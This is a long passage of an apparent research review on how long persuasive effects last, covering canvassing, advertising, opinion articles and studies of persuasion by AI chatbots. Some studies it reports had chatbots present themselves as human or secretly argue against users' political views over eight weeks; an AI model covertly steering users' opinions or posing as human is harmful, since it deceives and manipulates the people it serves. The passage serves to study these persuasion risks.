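*Deep canvassing* is a long, non-judgmental doorstep conversation in which a canvasser gives arguments and also asks about the voter's own experiences. *Durably reducing transphobia* (Broockman and Kalla, 2016) tested it in Miami, where the county had just passed a law protecting transgender people from discrimination. In conversations of about ten minutes, canvassers asked voters to explain their views on the law and showed them a video with arguments on both sides. They then asked voters about a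 time when others had judged them for being different, and encouraged them to relate it to what transgender people go through.

A year earlier, *Science* had published and then retracted an article by LaCour and Green about the same organisation's canvassing on same-sex marriage, so Broockman and Kalla had to establish whether the method worked at all.

Researchers recruited 1,825 registered voters to an online survey that seemed unrelated to canvassing. They assigned half to a doorstep conversation about transgender people and half to one about recycling, and 501 voters came to the door. Between 385 and 429 people answered each of four follow-up surveys, held after 3 days, 3 weeks, 6 weeks and 3 months. In every survey, the voters assigned to the conversation about transgender people were more accepting of transgender people than the recycling group. The difference was about 10 points on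 a "feeling thermometer", a scale for rating how warmly people feel towards a group.

Broockman and Kalla still found an effect after three months, but dividing it by the three-day effect doesn't give the exact share that remained. They warn that points on their scale of acceptance aren't strictly comparable between surveys, because the people answering and the weight given to each question changed slightly.

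Broockman and Kalla's question about the law shows how much wording can matter. After three days and after three weeks, the conversation appeared to have no effect on support for the law. At six weeks, they added a definition of "transgender" to the question, and support was 0.36 points higher in the treated group on a scale from −3 to +3. Anyone who plotted those answers without knowing about the new wording would think the effect had grown with time. Broockman and Kalla had registered their reasons for the change before running the six-week survey.

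They then showed everyone a television advertisement attacking such laws. Support fell immediately in both groups but had recovered in both by the three-month survey, while the difference between the groups stayed at 0.30 points. So the advertisement's effect faded while the conversation's remained, among the same people and on the same question. But because everyone saw the advertisement, its effect is a before-and-after change with no control group, and the 0.30-point difference only narrowly passes a one-sided significance test.

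### Comparing the figures

| Message | Study | First measured | Follow-up | Share left |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Television advertising, Texas | Gerber and colleagues | While it ran | Following week | About 0% |
| Television advertising, lower races | Hill and colleagues | Same day | About 5 days | About 0% (from a fitted curve) |
| Television advertising, presidential race | Hill and colleagues | Same day | 42 days | 5–10% (from a fitted curve) |
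| Nine interventions on a timed test | Lai and colleagues | At once | Hours to days | None detectable |
| Party cues | Tappin and Hewitt | At once | 3 days | 48% |
| Party cues | Coppock, working alone | At once | 10 days | About 0% |
| Opinion articles | Coppock and colleagues | At once | 10 and 30 days | About 50% both times |
| Corrections on immigration | Carnahan and colleagues | At once | Up to 4 weeks | Detectable, no share given |
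| Volunteer phone calls | Nickerson | 2–5 days | 6–10 weeks | 81%, very uncertain |
| Volunteer phone calls | Nickerson | 2–5 days | 12–16 weeks | None detectable |
| Deep canvassing | Broockman and Kalla | 3 days | 3 months | Detectable, no comparable share |

The third column makes the pattern in the table less clear than it looks. Both studies of live conversations first measured the effect days after the conversation, so their starting figures leave out whatever had already faded. The opinion articles show how much this can matter. After a month, about half of their effect remained if measured against the day people read them, but nearly all of it remained if measured against the tenth day. Suppose an effect drops to 60 percent of its original size within three days and to 49 percent after eight weeks. A researcher who first measured it on day three would report that about 81 percent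 of it lasted. The effects of the phone calls and the articles could therefore have faded in much the same way.

People's surroundings also differed. Texans were choosing a governor in the middle of a campaign, whereas readers of the Amtrak article probably heard little more about railway funding that month. The readers had been paid to read an entire argument, while many Texans must have been out of the room when Perry was on television. We can't tell from the table whether the effects of print last longer than those of video, because the topic, the audience and the amount of attention differed along with the medium.

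Comparisons within a single study are safer. The five articles were tested with the same design and delays, and roughly half of each one's effect lasted, so the stability isn't limited to one topic. The attack advertisement and the doorstep conversation can also be compared within one study, though the reservation about the missing control group still applies. Hill and colleagues' two sets of elections nearly allow the same kind of comparison, but the surveys came from different years. Coppock's party cues and the opinion articles had the same ten-day delay, but the articles' immediate effects were two to five times as large, and a smaller effect can become undetectable even if it fades no faster in proportion to its size.

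Even a rough idea of how fast effects fade changes how we value a message. J-PAL estimates that the Texas advertisements cost less than $5 for each vote they moved, and Coppock and colleagues consider 50 cents to $3 a reasonable price for each mind changed by an opinion article. Both calculations use the immediate effect. If we count only the effect that remains after a month, the article's price per changed mind roughly doubles, and the advertisements' price per vote can't be calculated because no moved votes remain.

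### Which messages get a follow-up

Researchers rarely measure a message's effect again later, and the messages they do follow up on are probably not typical. Lai and colleagues cite a review of 585 experiments on implicit associations, of which only 22 checked whether the change outlasted a single session. Nine of the 22 found a lasting change, seven found none and six had mixed results. Perhaps hundreds of experiments have tested party cues, but Tappin and Hewitt could name only one that included a later survey.

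Researchers seldom pay for a second survey unless they expect the first to find an effect. Lai and colleagues retested only the interventions that had already worked, and Tappin and Hewitt picked issues on which earlier research had found at least moderate effects. The table therefore describes messages that work immediately. It would probably have missed a message that had no effect on the day but changed people's minds a week later.

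Selection can bias the retained share in either direction. The share comes out too low if researchers follow up messages whose immediate effects were large by chance, though Lai and colleagues and Tappin and Hewitt avoided this by measuring their chosen messages again. A persuasive effect that lasts for months is more newsworthy than one that fades as expected, which would tend to make the published shares too high. A dramatic collapse is also publishable, as the Texas experiment showed. Middling results with wide intervals are the most likely to go unpublished, and there may be quite a few of them because most effects are small by the time of a follow-up.

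## How long the effects of conversations with AI last

About a month after a conversation with a persuasive chatbot, between a quarter and a little over half of the immediate effect usually remains. In the longest follow-up so far, about a seventh remained after five to ten months. Conversations that talk people out of conspiracy theories are the exception, because the drop in belief had hardly shrunk after two months.

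These shares aren't directly comparable with the 81 percent reported for volunteer phone calls, because chatbot experiments usually take their first measurement as soon as the conversation ends.

### Moral judgments after two weeks

In *Brief chatbot interactions produce lasting changes in human moral values* (Teng, Zhong and colleagues, 2026), 53 young adults in Hong Kong rated how immoral certain acts were on a nine-point scale. One act was a manager promoting a relative who performs poorly. Each participant then discussed four acts with a chatbot that tried to change their ratings, and four with a chatbot that avoided moral questions. About two weeks later, 47 of them rated the same acts again.

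The persuasive chatbot argued for leniency if a participant had rated an act above 5, and for a stricter judgment if the rating was below 5. Where it argued for leniency, the average rating fell from 7.48 to 6.98 right after the conversation and to 6.81 two weeks later. The ratings of the control acts also fell, from 5.58 to 5.38. After subtracting the change in the controls, the effect is 0.47 points both right after the conversation and two weeks later, although Teng and colleagues describe it as growing stronger over time.

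Noise in the first ratings could also produce this pattern, which looks like perfect persistence. The chatbot always pushed ratings towards the middle of the scale, and ratings that start out too high or too low by chance tend to move that way anyway (*regression to the mean*). The control acts can't fully correct for this, because their first ratings averaged close to the middle, where chance errors in each direction mostly cancel out. Teng and colleagues report that further analyses ruled out regression to the mean. A cleaner design would have randomised which way the chatbot argued.

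The conversations also changed how severely participants wanted to punish the wrongdoers, but this overall effect was gone at the follow-up. Teng and colleagues suggest that the chatbot had little lasting influence on punishment because its instructions covered only immorality. They also suggest that persuasion by AI may outlast ordinary social influence, since earlier research found that people stop conforming to others' judgments after about three days. Their experiment can't support that comparison because it had no human persuaders.

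### Policies, candidates and immigration after a month

In the first of the three British experiments on political persuasion, Hackenburg and colleagues found that 36 percent of GPT-4o's effect remained after a month. For a second set of conversations in the same experiment, the figure was 42 percent. If the effects decayed at a constant rate, their half-lives were about 20 and 24 days. The two results are close enough to suggest that the first wasn't a fluke.

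The American election experiment is harder to interpret because its initial effect was so small. *AI chatbots can persuade voters* reports that participants' candidate preference moved by about 2 to 3 points on a scale of 0 to 100 after three rounds of messages with a chatbot. When Lin and colleagues compared the groups directly, rather than by regression, 26 percent of that effect remained, which is less than one point.

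They also asked people how likely they were to vote. Right after the conversation, Harris supporters who had talked with the pro-Harris chatbot put their chance of voting 2.1 points higher than those who had talked with the pro-Trump one. The corresponding difference among Trump supporters was 2.2 points. At the follow-up, 42 percent of the difference remained among Harris supporters and 36 percent among Trump supporters, but neither result was statistically significant. These shares are similar to the British ones, but the data are also consistent with no lasting effect. In a Massachusetts experiment on legalizing psychedelic drugs, the same researchers found immediate effects of 10 points or more, which would have been much easier to follow over time.

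Chen, Kalla and colleagues (2025) found a larger effect in *A Framework to Assess the Persuasion Risks Large Language Model Chatbots Pose*. They randomly assigned 5,198 Americans to four groups. Two groups chatted with Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which argued that illegal immigrants should be eligible for the lower tuition fees that state colleges charge residents. It presented itself as an AI to one group and as a human to the other. A third group watched a three-minute video in which a teacher described excellent students who couldn't afford college because of their immigration status. The fourth group, the controls, watched an unrelated video.

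Chen and colleagues averaged three questions about immigration policy, each on a five-point scale. The chatbot's effect on this average was 0.363 points immediately and 0.206 points five weeks later, when 3,412 people responded. The effect of the teacher's video was 0.349 points and then 0.196 points. About 57 percent of the chatbot's effect and about 56 percent of the video's remained. Both shares are approximate because a third of the participants did not return, and the immediate figures may include them. If the errors in the two surveys are independent, the standard errors of these shares are about 10 percentage points for the chatbot and 12 for the video.

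Whether the chatbot claimed to be human made no detectable difference. The two versions differed by 0.00 points immediately and by 0.018 points after five weeks (standard error 0.038).

More of the effect lasted here than in Britain, and the topic, the questions or the participants seem likelier explanations than the style of the conversation. Chen and colleagues based the chatbot's instructions on training materials for deep canvassers, and told it to listen, build rapport and show compassion. But the effect of the video, which couldn't listen to participants, lasted just as well. Some of the difference from Britain could also be chance, since the margins of error are wide.

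### Political attitudes after five to ten months

Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues waited much longer than anyone before them to measure whether the effects lasted. Between October 2025 and May 2026, they ran three experiments in which people discussed one of ten British policies by text with either an AI system or a human persuader. The median conversation lasted 14 minutes, and participants weren't told whether their partner was an AI or a human. The control group chatted with an AI about something unrelated to politics.

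The human competitors included ordinary online workers, the best performers from a persuasion tournament, professional canvassers and 56 elite debaters, four of whom had been world champions. The best could win prizes of up to £1,000, except among the ordinary workers, whose bonuses were much smaller. The AI models came from Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and xAI. The models' replies averaged 294 words and appeared almost instantly, while the debaters took about a minute and a half to write 54 words.

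In September 2026, the researchers asked participants about the same policies again. The median delay was 10 months in the first two experiments and 5 months in the third. Among those who responded, the AI systems had initially moved attitudes by 12.9 points, of which 1.9 remained (interval 0.4 to 3.3). The human persuaders' effect fell from 7.3 points to 0.4, which was no longer detectable.

AI was still more persuasive than the humans at the follow-up, but its lead had shrunk from 5.6 points to 1.5 (interval 0.5 to 2.4). This lead is known more precisely than the AI systems' effect against the controls because there were relatively few controls. The first two experiments had 1,547 control conversations and 6,489 in which an AI system argued without limits on its speed or length.

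The retained share was 14 percent for AI and 5 percent for humans. The later human effect is so uncertain that the two true shares could easily be equal, so these figures don't show that persuasion by AI lasts longer. Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues had reason to expect the AI's effect to fade faster, because a rapid stream of long messages leaves people less time to think of objections, and earlier research suggests that changes of mind made with less thought tend to fade sooner. They found no sign that it did.

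The one-month and ten-month results also suggest that the decay slows over time. If the half-life were always 20 days, as the British one-month figure implies, an effect of 12.9 points would have fallen to less than a thousandth of a point after ten months, whereas it was still 1.9 points. A constant half-life that left 14 percent after ten months would be about 106 days, but then some 82 percent should have remained after one month, more than twice what Hackenburg and colleagues found. The experiments used different policies and AI models, so the comparison isn't exact, but no constant half-life comes close to fitting both results. The effects of presidential advertising and newspaper opinion articles flattened out in a similar way.

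There are two reasons to be cautious about the 1.9 points. Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues preregistered their experiments (published the plan before collecting the data) but not the follow-up, though they used the preregistered statistical models for it. Participants also had about four conversations each on average. The conversations within each experiment covered different policies, but some people discussed the same policy again in a later experiment, so a little of the remaining effect may come from more than one conversation.

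### Donations after four and a half months

A fourth experiment tested whether persuasion could change how much people gave to charity. Participants received a £1 bonus and could give any part of it to Save the Children. Some first talked with Claude Opus 4.6, and others with one of 18 canvassers from a firm that had raised more than £800,000 for the charity. The AI increased the average donation by 21.3 pence compared with the control group, and the canvassers increased it by 6.6 pence.

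About four and a half months later, the researchers gave participants another £1 and the same choice. Neither effect was still detectable. The AI's lead over the canvassers had fallen from 14.7 pence to 1.4 pence, with an interval from −2.2 to 5.0.

The data don't settle whether effects on behaviour fade faster than effects on attitudes. In the attitude experiments, 27 percent of AI's lead over humans remained. The same share of 14.7 pence would be about 4 pence, which is inside the interval for donations. The second donation was also a new decision rather than a repeat of the old measurement. Someone who gave generously the first time may feel they have done their part, even if they still think as highly of the charity as they did after the conversation.

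The table puts these results side by side.

| What people were asked about | Study | Delay | Immediate effect | Effect at follow-up | Share left |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Immoral acts (chatbot argued for leniency) | Teng and colleagues | 14–16 days | 0.47 on a 9-point scale | 0.47 | About 100%, weak evidence |
| British policies, GPT-4o | Hackenburg and colleagues | 1 month | 8.80 on a 100-point scale | 3.17 | 36% |
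| Harris or Trump | Lin and colleagues | Over a month | About 2–3 on a 100-point scale | Under 1 | 26%, not significant |
| Immigration, chatbot | Chen and colleagues | 5 weeks | 0.363 on a 5-point scale | 0.206 | About 57% |
| Immigration, teacher's video | Chen and colleagues | 5 weeks | 0.349 on a 5-point scale | 0.196 | About 56% |
| British policies, several AI models | Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues | 5–10 months | 12.9 on a 100-point scale | 1.9 | 14% |
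| British policies, human persuaders | Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues | 5–10 months | 7.3 on a 100-point scale | 0.4 | 5%, not detectable |

### Whether the best message stays the best

An optimizer that learns from immediate effects will still choose the right message if the ranking of messages stays the same over time. The ranking held in the immigration experiment, where the chatbot and the video were practically tied both on the day and five weeks later. AI also remained more persuasive than humans after five to ten months, so a campaign that chose between them based on immediate effects would have made the same choice based on the later results.

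The smaller gap makes differences between messages harder to see. Detecting AI's later lead of 1.5 points as reliably as its original lead of 5.6 points would take about 14 times as many people, even if their answers varied no more than before.

*Divergent Paths to Depolarization* (2026) may show a ranking that changed. Participants argued about politics with an AI system. Those who argued for the view they actually held softened towards the other side immediately. Those who had to argue against their own view while the AI defended it seemed to get better at seeing the other side's perspective, but this improvement came later and lasted longer.

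A message has a *sleeper effect* when it influences people more after some time than it did at first. *Divergent Paths* suggests that the AI's eloquent defence of what people really believed held back any change in their views on the day, and that they then forgot the AI's arguments sooner than their own. The result may not be real, because the analysis was exploratory and the follow-up sample was so small that participants who had worked without AI couldn't provide a reliable baseline. If a larger study confirmed the effect, an optimizer that scored people on the day would choose the wrong exercise.

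### Repeated conversations

If most of an effect fades, a persuader could try again. Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues leave open whether repeated conversations would maintain the effect or increase it. That depends on how much each new conversation adds and how much of the earlier effect remains.

Suppose the residents of the invented town had a conversation every month, each conversation added 10 points, and 30 percent of the accumulated effect survived until the next one. Support would be 10 points higher after the first conversation, 13 after the second and 13.9 after the third. It would level off at 10 ÷ (1 − 0.3), or about 14.3 points, after each conversation and fall to 4.3 just before the next. Under these assumptions, repetition maintains some of the effect but can't make it grow indefinitely.

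With weekly conversations and the same rate of decay, the peak would be about 41 points. That is hard to believe, because by the fifth week the residents would have heard the arguments before, and many who were open to persuasion would already have changed their views. But if the decay slows over time, more of the effect would accumulate than this formula allows. Only an experiment can show the net effect.

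The closest thing to such an experiment lasted eight weeks. Kalla (2026), in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, randomly assigned 3,160 people to three groups. One group used a chatbot that secretly argued against their view on an economic policy whenever the subject came up naturally. The second used an ordinary chatbot, and the third did the same but then had a single, openly persuasive conversation.

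Eight weeks of stealth persuasion moved attitudes by 0.034 standard deviations, while the single overt conversation moved them by 0.36. On a two-answer version of the policy question, these effects correspond to 1 and 21 percentage points. If the three groups were about the same size, a simple comparison of two of them would have a margin of error of about 0.09 standard deviations. Adjusting for people's earlier attitudes would reduce the margin, but an effect of 0.034 would still be hard to distinguish from zero.

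The timing probably favoured the overt conversation. It came after the period of ordinary use, so the 0.36 is most likely an immediate effect, whereas the effects of many stealth arguments would have had weeks to fade before a final survey. But timing can't explain the whole gap. If the overt conversation's effect faded as fast as GPT-4o's did in Britain, 0.13 standard deviations would remain after a month, almost four times the stealth effect. If it fell to 14 percent of its initial size, as Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues found after most of a year, 0.05 would remain.

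Openness itself doesn't seem to make a conversation more persuasive either. *Just the Facts* (2026), a study of AI conversations about conspiracy theories, found no detectable difference when participants knew in advance that the AI would try to persuade them. Chen and colleagues also found that it didn't matter whether the chatbot admitted to being an AI. The advantage of the overt conversation more likely comes from several minutes of concentrated argument on one subject.

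Kalla concludes that survey experiments probably overstate the danger that AI persuasion poses to democracies, because a chatbot can't force its users into an overtly persuasive conversation. Chen and colleagues, including Kalla, had made a related point a year earlier. People have to receive a message before they can accept it, and in a survey experiment the researchers ensure that they receive it by paying them.

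That is a sound argument about how many people a chatbot could influence in ordinary use, but the experiment provides little evidence about whether repetition offsets decay. The stealth effect might be small because the policy rarely came up, because a passing remark has little influence, or because each small effect had faded before the next remark. To isolate the effect of repetition, researchers would have to give some people one overt conversation and others several, and survey everyone weeks after the last conversation.

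### Why conspiracy beliefs may be different

In *Durably reducing conspiracy beliefs through dialogues with AI* (Costello, Pennycook and Rand, 2024), participants described a conspiracy theory they believed in, and a version of GPT-4 tried to talk them out of it. Two months later, the reduction in their belief had hardly shrunk. The length of the delay doesn't explain why the effect faded more in the British results, since more than half of the effect on policy attitudes had already gone after one month.

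*Just the Facts* varied the AI's instructions to find out which parts of the conversation lowered belief. Asking for short answers cut the AI's side from 1,226 words to 588 and its factual claims from about 26 to 18, but did not detectably weaken the effect. Belief still fell by 13.8 points. The only change that clearly reduced the effect was telling the AI to persuade without evidence or reasoned counterarguments.

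But the conversations about British policies also relied on facts. When Hackenburg and colleagues told AI models to focus on information, the immediate effect rose from 8.3 to 10.6 points, and no other strategy they tried worked as well. In the later experiments, the AI systems made about 37 checkable claims per conversation. Facts seem to help in both cases, so their presence alone can't explain why one effect lasted and the other faded.

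However, the facts may have worked differently in the two cases. Many conspiracy theories depend on a few supposed proofs. Someone who thinks the moon landings were faked because the flag seems to wave may lose their main reason for believing it when they learn that a rod held the flag out. They have only one fact to remember, and it answers a question they already had. A resident who hears 37 claims about a housing policy may remember hardly any of them a month later. This explanation is plausible but untested, and comparing what people remember in each case would be a good way to check it.

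How long a change in belief lasts may also depend on what people hear afterwards. In *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained*, Costello, Pelrine and colleagues (2026) had AI models discuss conspiracy theories with 3,996 Americans who were unsure whether the theories were true. The models could substantially raise belief in the theories as well as lower it. A later correction reversed the increase, so changes in conspiracy beliefs are not always permanent.

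Someone who has given up a theory about the moon landings may hear little more about it for two months, while a voter in a presidential campaign hears the other side every day. This difference would help explain why so little of the effect on candidate preference remained. It fits the immigration experiment less well, because immigration is among the most disputed subjects in American politics, yet more than half of the effect remained after five weeks, a larger share than for the British policies.

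How long the effect lasts could also depend on the kind of question. Whether a conspiracy took place is a question of fact, and corrections of false beliefs about immigration could still have an effect after four weeks. Support for a policy depends partly on facts, but also on how much people care about the consequences and what their friends and party think. A person might remember everything the AI said about the cost of a policy and still gradually return to their old opinion. If so, a follow-up survey should show that people's knowledge lasts longer than their change of attitude.

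Regression to the mean could also explain some of the apparent stability, if people qualify for a study by rating a conspiracy theory as very likely. It may account for part of the 13.8-point drop in *Just the Facts*, because that figure is a before-and-after change.

None of these explanations accounts for all the results, and the studies differ in too many ways to choose between them. A better test would have the same AI system discuss a conspiracy theory with some people, a widely debated policy with others and an obscure policy with the rest. Two months later, everyone would answer questions about their opinion and the facts they remembered. If the change in opinion on the obscure policy lasted as long as the change in conspiracy beliefs, opposing messages would be the most likely reason why other effects fade faster. If it faded like the change on the debated policy, the more likely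 reason would be something about the conspiracy beliefs themselves.

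## Why some changes fade and others last

The timing of an effect's decline is a first clue to why it declined. If the effect shrinks by the same proportion every week, people may be forgetting the message at a steady rate. If it drops quickly and then holds, the part that faded and the part that lasted probably had different causes.

### The shape of decay

Let *R*(*t*) be the share of the immediate effect that remains after time *t*. Three simple formulas describe how it might fall:

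- Exponential decay: *R*(*t*) = *e*^(−*kt*). The effect loses the same proportion in every equal period, so it has a constant half-life of about 0.69 ÷ *k*.
- Power-law decay: *R*(*t*) = (1 + *t*)^(−*b*). The proportional loss slows down as time passes.
- Exponential decay to a floor: *R*(*t*) = *f* + (1 − *f*)*e*^(−*kt*). A share *f* never fades, and the rest has a constant half-life.

Suppose 40 percent of a persuasive effect remains after one month, roughly as with GPT-4o's effect on British policy attitudes. Under exponential decay, 40 percent of the effect survives each month, so the share left after ten months is 0.4¹⁰, or about 0.01 percent. Under power-law decay, the share left after *t* months is (1 + *t*)^(−*b*). Setting 2^(−*b*) = 0.4 gives a *b* of about 1.32, so the share left after ten months is 11^(−1.32), or about 4 percent. When Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues followed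 up with their participants after five to ten months, 14 percent of the AI effect remained.

The figures of 40 and 14 come from different studies, so a curve fitted through both wouldn't describe either study. But they show how wrong an extrapolation from one month can be. The power law's prediction also depends on the unit of time, because the 1 in its formula stands for one unit. With *t* in days instead of months, the same 40 percent at one month leads to 22 percent at ten months.

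| Curve (all give 40% at one month) | Three months | Ten months | Five years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exponential | 6% | 0.01% | Practically 0% |
| Power law, *t* in months | 16% | 4% | 0.4% |
| Power law, *t* in days | 30% | 22% | 14% |
| Exponential to a floor of 14% | 16% | 14% | 14% |

The floor in the last row is the later study's result, so its match at ten months is not evidence for it. A second follow-up at three months would rule out some of these curves, but it couldn't distinguish the floor from the power law in months.

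The effect of the newspaper opinion articles seems more likely to have reached a real floor, since it fell by about half in 10 days and then hardly changed. Coppock calls this a "hockey stick" pattern. He suggests that an argument seems unusually important to someone who has just read it, and that it soon loses some of that importance, though the reader still remembers it. But with only two follow-ups within a month, we can't tell a floor from a very slow decline.

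An effect can also flatten out because it combines parts that fade at different rates. Suppose 5 of the town's 10 points have a half-life of a week and the other 5 have a half-life of a year. Each part decays exponentially, but the total drops to about 5 points in the first month and is still nearly 3 after ten months. This raises the question of what kind of change fades slowly.

### New information and temporary emphasis

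Coppock answers this with a model in which a person's opinion is a weighted sum of considerations:

opinion = *w*₁*c*₁ + *w*₂*c*₂ + …

Each *c* is a reason for or against something, and each *w* is the weight the person gives it. A resident of the town might weigh cleaner air against lost trade for the shops. A message about children's lungs makes cleaner air more *accessible* as a reason, meaning it comes to mind more easily, and this raises its weight for a while. The resident gets a new reason from a report that shops in a neighbouring town gained customers after a similar ban.

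Coppock expected new reasons to last longer than changes in the weight of existing ones. In his hypothetical example, a message raises the weight of an existing reason from 0.5 to 0.8, but ten days later it has fallen to 0.6, so a third of the change remains. A new reason starts with a weight of 0.3 and falls to 0.2, so two thirds remains. He expected an intermediate result for messages that connect something people already value to an issue where they hadn't thought of applying it.

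To test the theory, he sorted his 18 experiments by how well he expected their effects to last. On average, 44 percent of the effect remained at the ten-day follow-up. The figure was 18 percent where he had predicted weak persistence, 34 percent for moderate and 58 percent for strong. Graphs of research on whether the death penalty deters crime kept 93 percent of their effect. Describing gun control as a matter of public safety or of individual rights had a clear immediate effect, but none of it remained at the follow-up.

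Coppock also found essentially no relationship between the size of an immediate effect and the share of it that remained, so his results don't support the simpler theory that large effects last and small ones don't.

The three averages fit the theory, but the lowest one depends mostly on a single experiment. Coppock gave more weight to precise results, and one very precise experiment supplies about 85 percent of the weight in the "weak" group. Participants in that experiment were told what most economists thought of several policies, and only 15 percent of the effect remained. The message arguably contained new information, but Coppock considered this and decided that the message worked mainly as a hint about the correct answer. Without this experiment, the weak group's average would be 37 percent, with a standard error of about 10 percentage points. That is no lower than the moderate group's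 average, though the strong group's would still be the highest.

The participants also mattered. Coppock ran three of the experiments twice, once on Mechanical Turk and once with a nationally representative sample. For arguments about free trade, 49 percent of the effect remained on Mechanical Turk and 12 percent in the national sample. For senators' statements about government spending, the shares were 60 and 21 percent. The results of the third pair, about political polarization, hardly differed. The first two gaps are uncertain, but they are nearly as large as the gap between the weak and strong groups. All the experiments in the strong group took place on Mechanical Turk, which may have made their effects look more lasting.

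Coppock registered his predictions in advance for ten of the experiments, and he admits where he would have predicted differently in hindsight. The evidence favours new information over temporary emphasis as the explanation for lasting change, but it doesn't show which information will last, as the economists' verdicts demonstrate.

### Opinions kept and opinions rebuilt

People might change their opinion while they read, then keep the new opinion and forget the reasons for it. If so, the change can outlast any memory of the message. Or they might remember only scraps of information and put together an opinion each time somebody asks, in which case the change should fade as they forget.

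Some evidence for stored opinions comes from *The Sleeper Effect in Persuasion* (Kumkale and Albarracín, 2004), which combined 72 data sets from experiments that measured persuasion at least twice. When a message came from a source people trusted, their memory of its content fell by 0.7 to 0.9 standard deviations between the two measurements, depending on the statistical model, while their agreement with it fell by only about 0.2. Few of the experiments measured memory, so the two figures describe partly different people. Still, agreement would be unlikely to fall so little if it depended on remembering the arguments, unless people remembered just the one that had convinced them.

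*How people can become persuaded by weak messages presented by credible communicators* (Albarracín, Kumkale and Poyner-Del Vento, 2017) makes the case for rebuilt opinions. In the first of its three experiments, 215 students read two advertisements for an invented party in a student election, one giving the party's arguments and the other describing its candidates. For some students, the candidates were untrustworthy but the arguments were strong, including a promise of financial support for students with good grades. For the others, the candidates were trustworthy but the arguments were weak, including a plan to put cameras in the registrar's office so that students could check the queue from home.

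After giving their opinion of the party, the students answered questions that drew their attention to either the arguments or the candidates. About 45 minutes later, they gave their opinion again. Across the three experiments, which directed attention in different ways, strong arguments gained influence among people who had focused on the arguments, and trustworthy candidates did so among those who had focused on the candidates.

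In the first experiment the questions came after the first rating, so they can't have affected it. Students who had stored their opinion should have repeated it, whatever the questions were about. But the questions may have made them reconsider and form a new opinion, which they then stored. The experiments therefore show that attention and memory can change an opinion later, but don't rule out stored opinions.

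If people do rebuild their opinions, those who remember a persuasive conversation should keep more of its effect. Lin and colleagues looked for this in their American election experiment. In the follow-up, they asked people what they remembered of the chat, and GPT-4o classified each answer as recalling something or nothing. By their regression method, the share of the change in candidate preference that lasted was 0.17 higher among people who remembered something. The interval runs from −0.05 to 0.40, so the true difference could be zero or larger than the overall estimate of 0.34.

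The results for voting likelihood and vote choice were just as unclear. The measure of memory was also crude, because it would count someone who remembered only that the chatbot had been polite the same as someone who could repeat its best argument. The estimate for candidate preference is in the direction one would expect if memory makes persuasion last, but it is much too imprecise to confirm that.

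### Depth of thought

The *elaboration likelihood model*, which the psychologists Richard Petty and John Cacioppo set out in 1986, explains persistence by elaboration, or how carefully people think about a message's arguments. People who are able and motivated to think carefully take the *central route* and change their opinion in line with their own thoughts about the issue. Others take a *peripheral route* and rely on a shortcut, such as the speaker's credentials. The model predicts that change by the central route will last longer.

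Kumkale and Albarracín describe two relevant experiments, both of which used a message followed by a disclaimer. Mazursky and Schul asked some participants to imagine driving an advertised car and to write down their thoughts about each argument. Between the two measurements, persuasion rose by 0.59 standard deviations in this group and fell by 0.26 among people who weren't given the instructions. Priester and colleagues found a rise of 0.61 among people who generally enjoy thinking hard and a fall of 0.17 among those who don't. The differences are in the predicted direction, but the experiments were small, and even the rise of 0.61 in the second could have been due to chance.

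On the depth-of-thought account, we might expect persuasion to fade faster after AI's rapid, lengthy messages than after human ones, but Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues did not find this. Their result is only weak evidence against the account, because the share of persuasion that lasted after human messages is so uncertain, and because people may have thought just as much when they talked to the AI. When the researchers limited an AI system to replies of about 50 words, written at human speed, participants' ratings of how much they had learned and how strong the arguments were fell by about 12 points on a 100-point scale. This suggests that people who received the longer, faster replies at least believed they were taking in more.

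The number of factual claims in a conversation strongly predicted how persuasive it was, and the researchers give three possible reasons. Each claim might add a little persuasion. More claims might raise the chance that one of them suits the listener. Or people might take a long list as a sign of a strong case without weighing what is on it. Only the last of these is a peripheral shortcut, so only it should lead to rapid fading. Comparing the share of the effect that lasts for the full-speed and slowed-down AI would test this better than comparing AI with humans, since everything but the speed and length of the messages could stay the same.

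### Messages that come later

People hear other messages in the weeks after an experiment. Someone who has read that a policy protects public safety may soon hear that it threatens individual rights. Coppock mentions such competing messages as one reason why changes of emphasis might not last.

Lin and colleagues tested a version of this by asking people in the follow-up how much attention they had paid to election news in the past month, on a scale from 0 to 100. The share of the change in candidate preference that lasted fell by 0.003 for each extra point of attention, which was not statistically significant. Between people who had paid no attention and people who had paid the most, that is a difference of 0.3, nearly as large as the overall estimate of 0.34. The experiment found no clear sign that news makes persuasion fade, but it could easily have missed a large effect. People also chose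 how much news to follow, and those who follow a lot of it may have firmer opinions to begin with.

A competing message's advantage can be temporary. *In Search of Reliable Persuasion Effects* (Pratkanis, Leippe and colleagues, 1988) describes a 1959 laboratory experiment by Miller and Campbell in which people received two opposing messages in quick succession. The second message had more influence immediately afterwards, but the first had more after a delay.

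Later messages may weaken the effect of an earlier one even when they don't disagree with it. In an earlier study from the same series as Pratkanis and colleagues', Baumgardner and colleagues had people read many short persuasive messages in a single session. The effects faded fast, particularly when the topics were similar, probably because people mixed the messages up in memory. If so, a resident who hears five more arguments about traffic might forget the one that had changed their mind, even if all five favour the same plan.

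### Rehearsal and repetition

News coverage can remind people of a message as well as contradict it. This could explain the one exception in Lin and colleagues' results. Talking with the pro-Harris chatbot made Harris supporters more likely to say they would vote, and slightly more of this increase lasted among those who followed the news closely.

*Psychological booster shots targeting memory increase long-term resistance against misinformation* (2025) tests reminders of *inoculation* messages, which prepare people for misleading claims before they meet them. In one experiment, people read an inoculation message about climate science. Immediately afterwards, or about 10 or 30 days later, they saw a petition that falsely suggested scientists disagree about whether humans are warming the planet. The researchers expected the protection to last 10 days but not 30, and gave some people the message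 again on day 10 to see whether this would extend it. They also compared two explanations for lasting protection, that people remember the message and that they stay motivated to defend themselves. According to the title, boosters aimed at memory increased long-term resistance.

Carnahan and colleagues found that repeating a correction about immigration also made its effect last longer. But a second reading is both a reminder and a new treatment, so it might persuade people again even if they had forgotten the first. Asking people to recall the message without showing it again would separate the effect of rehearsal from that of a second exposure.

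### The sleeper effect

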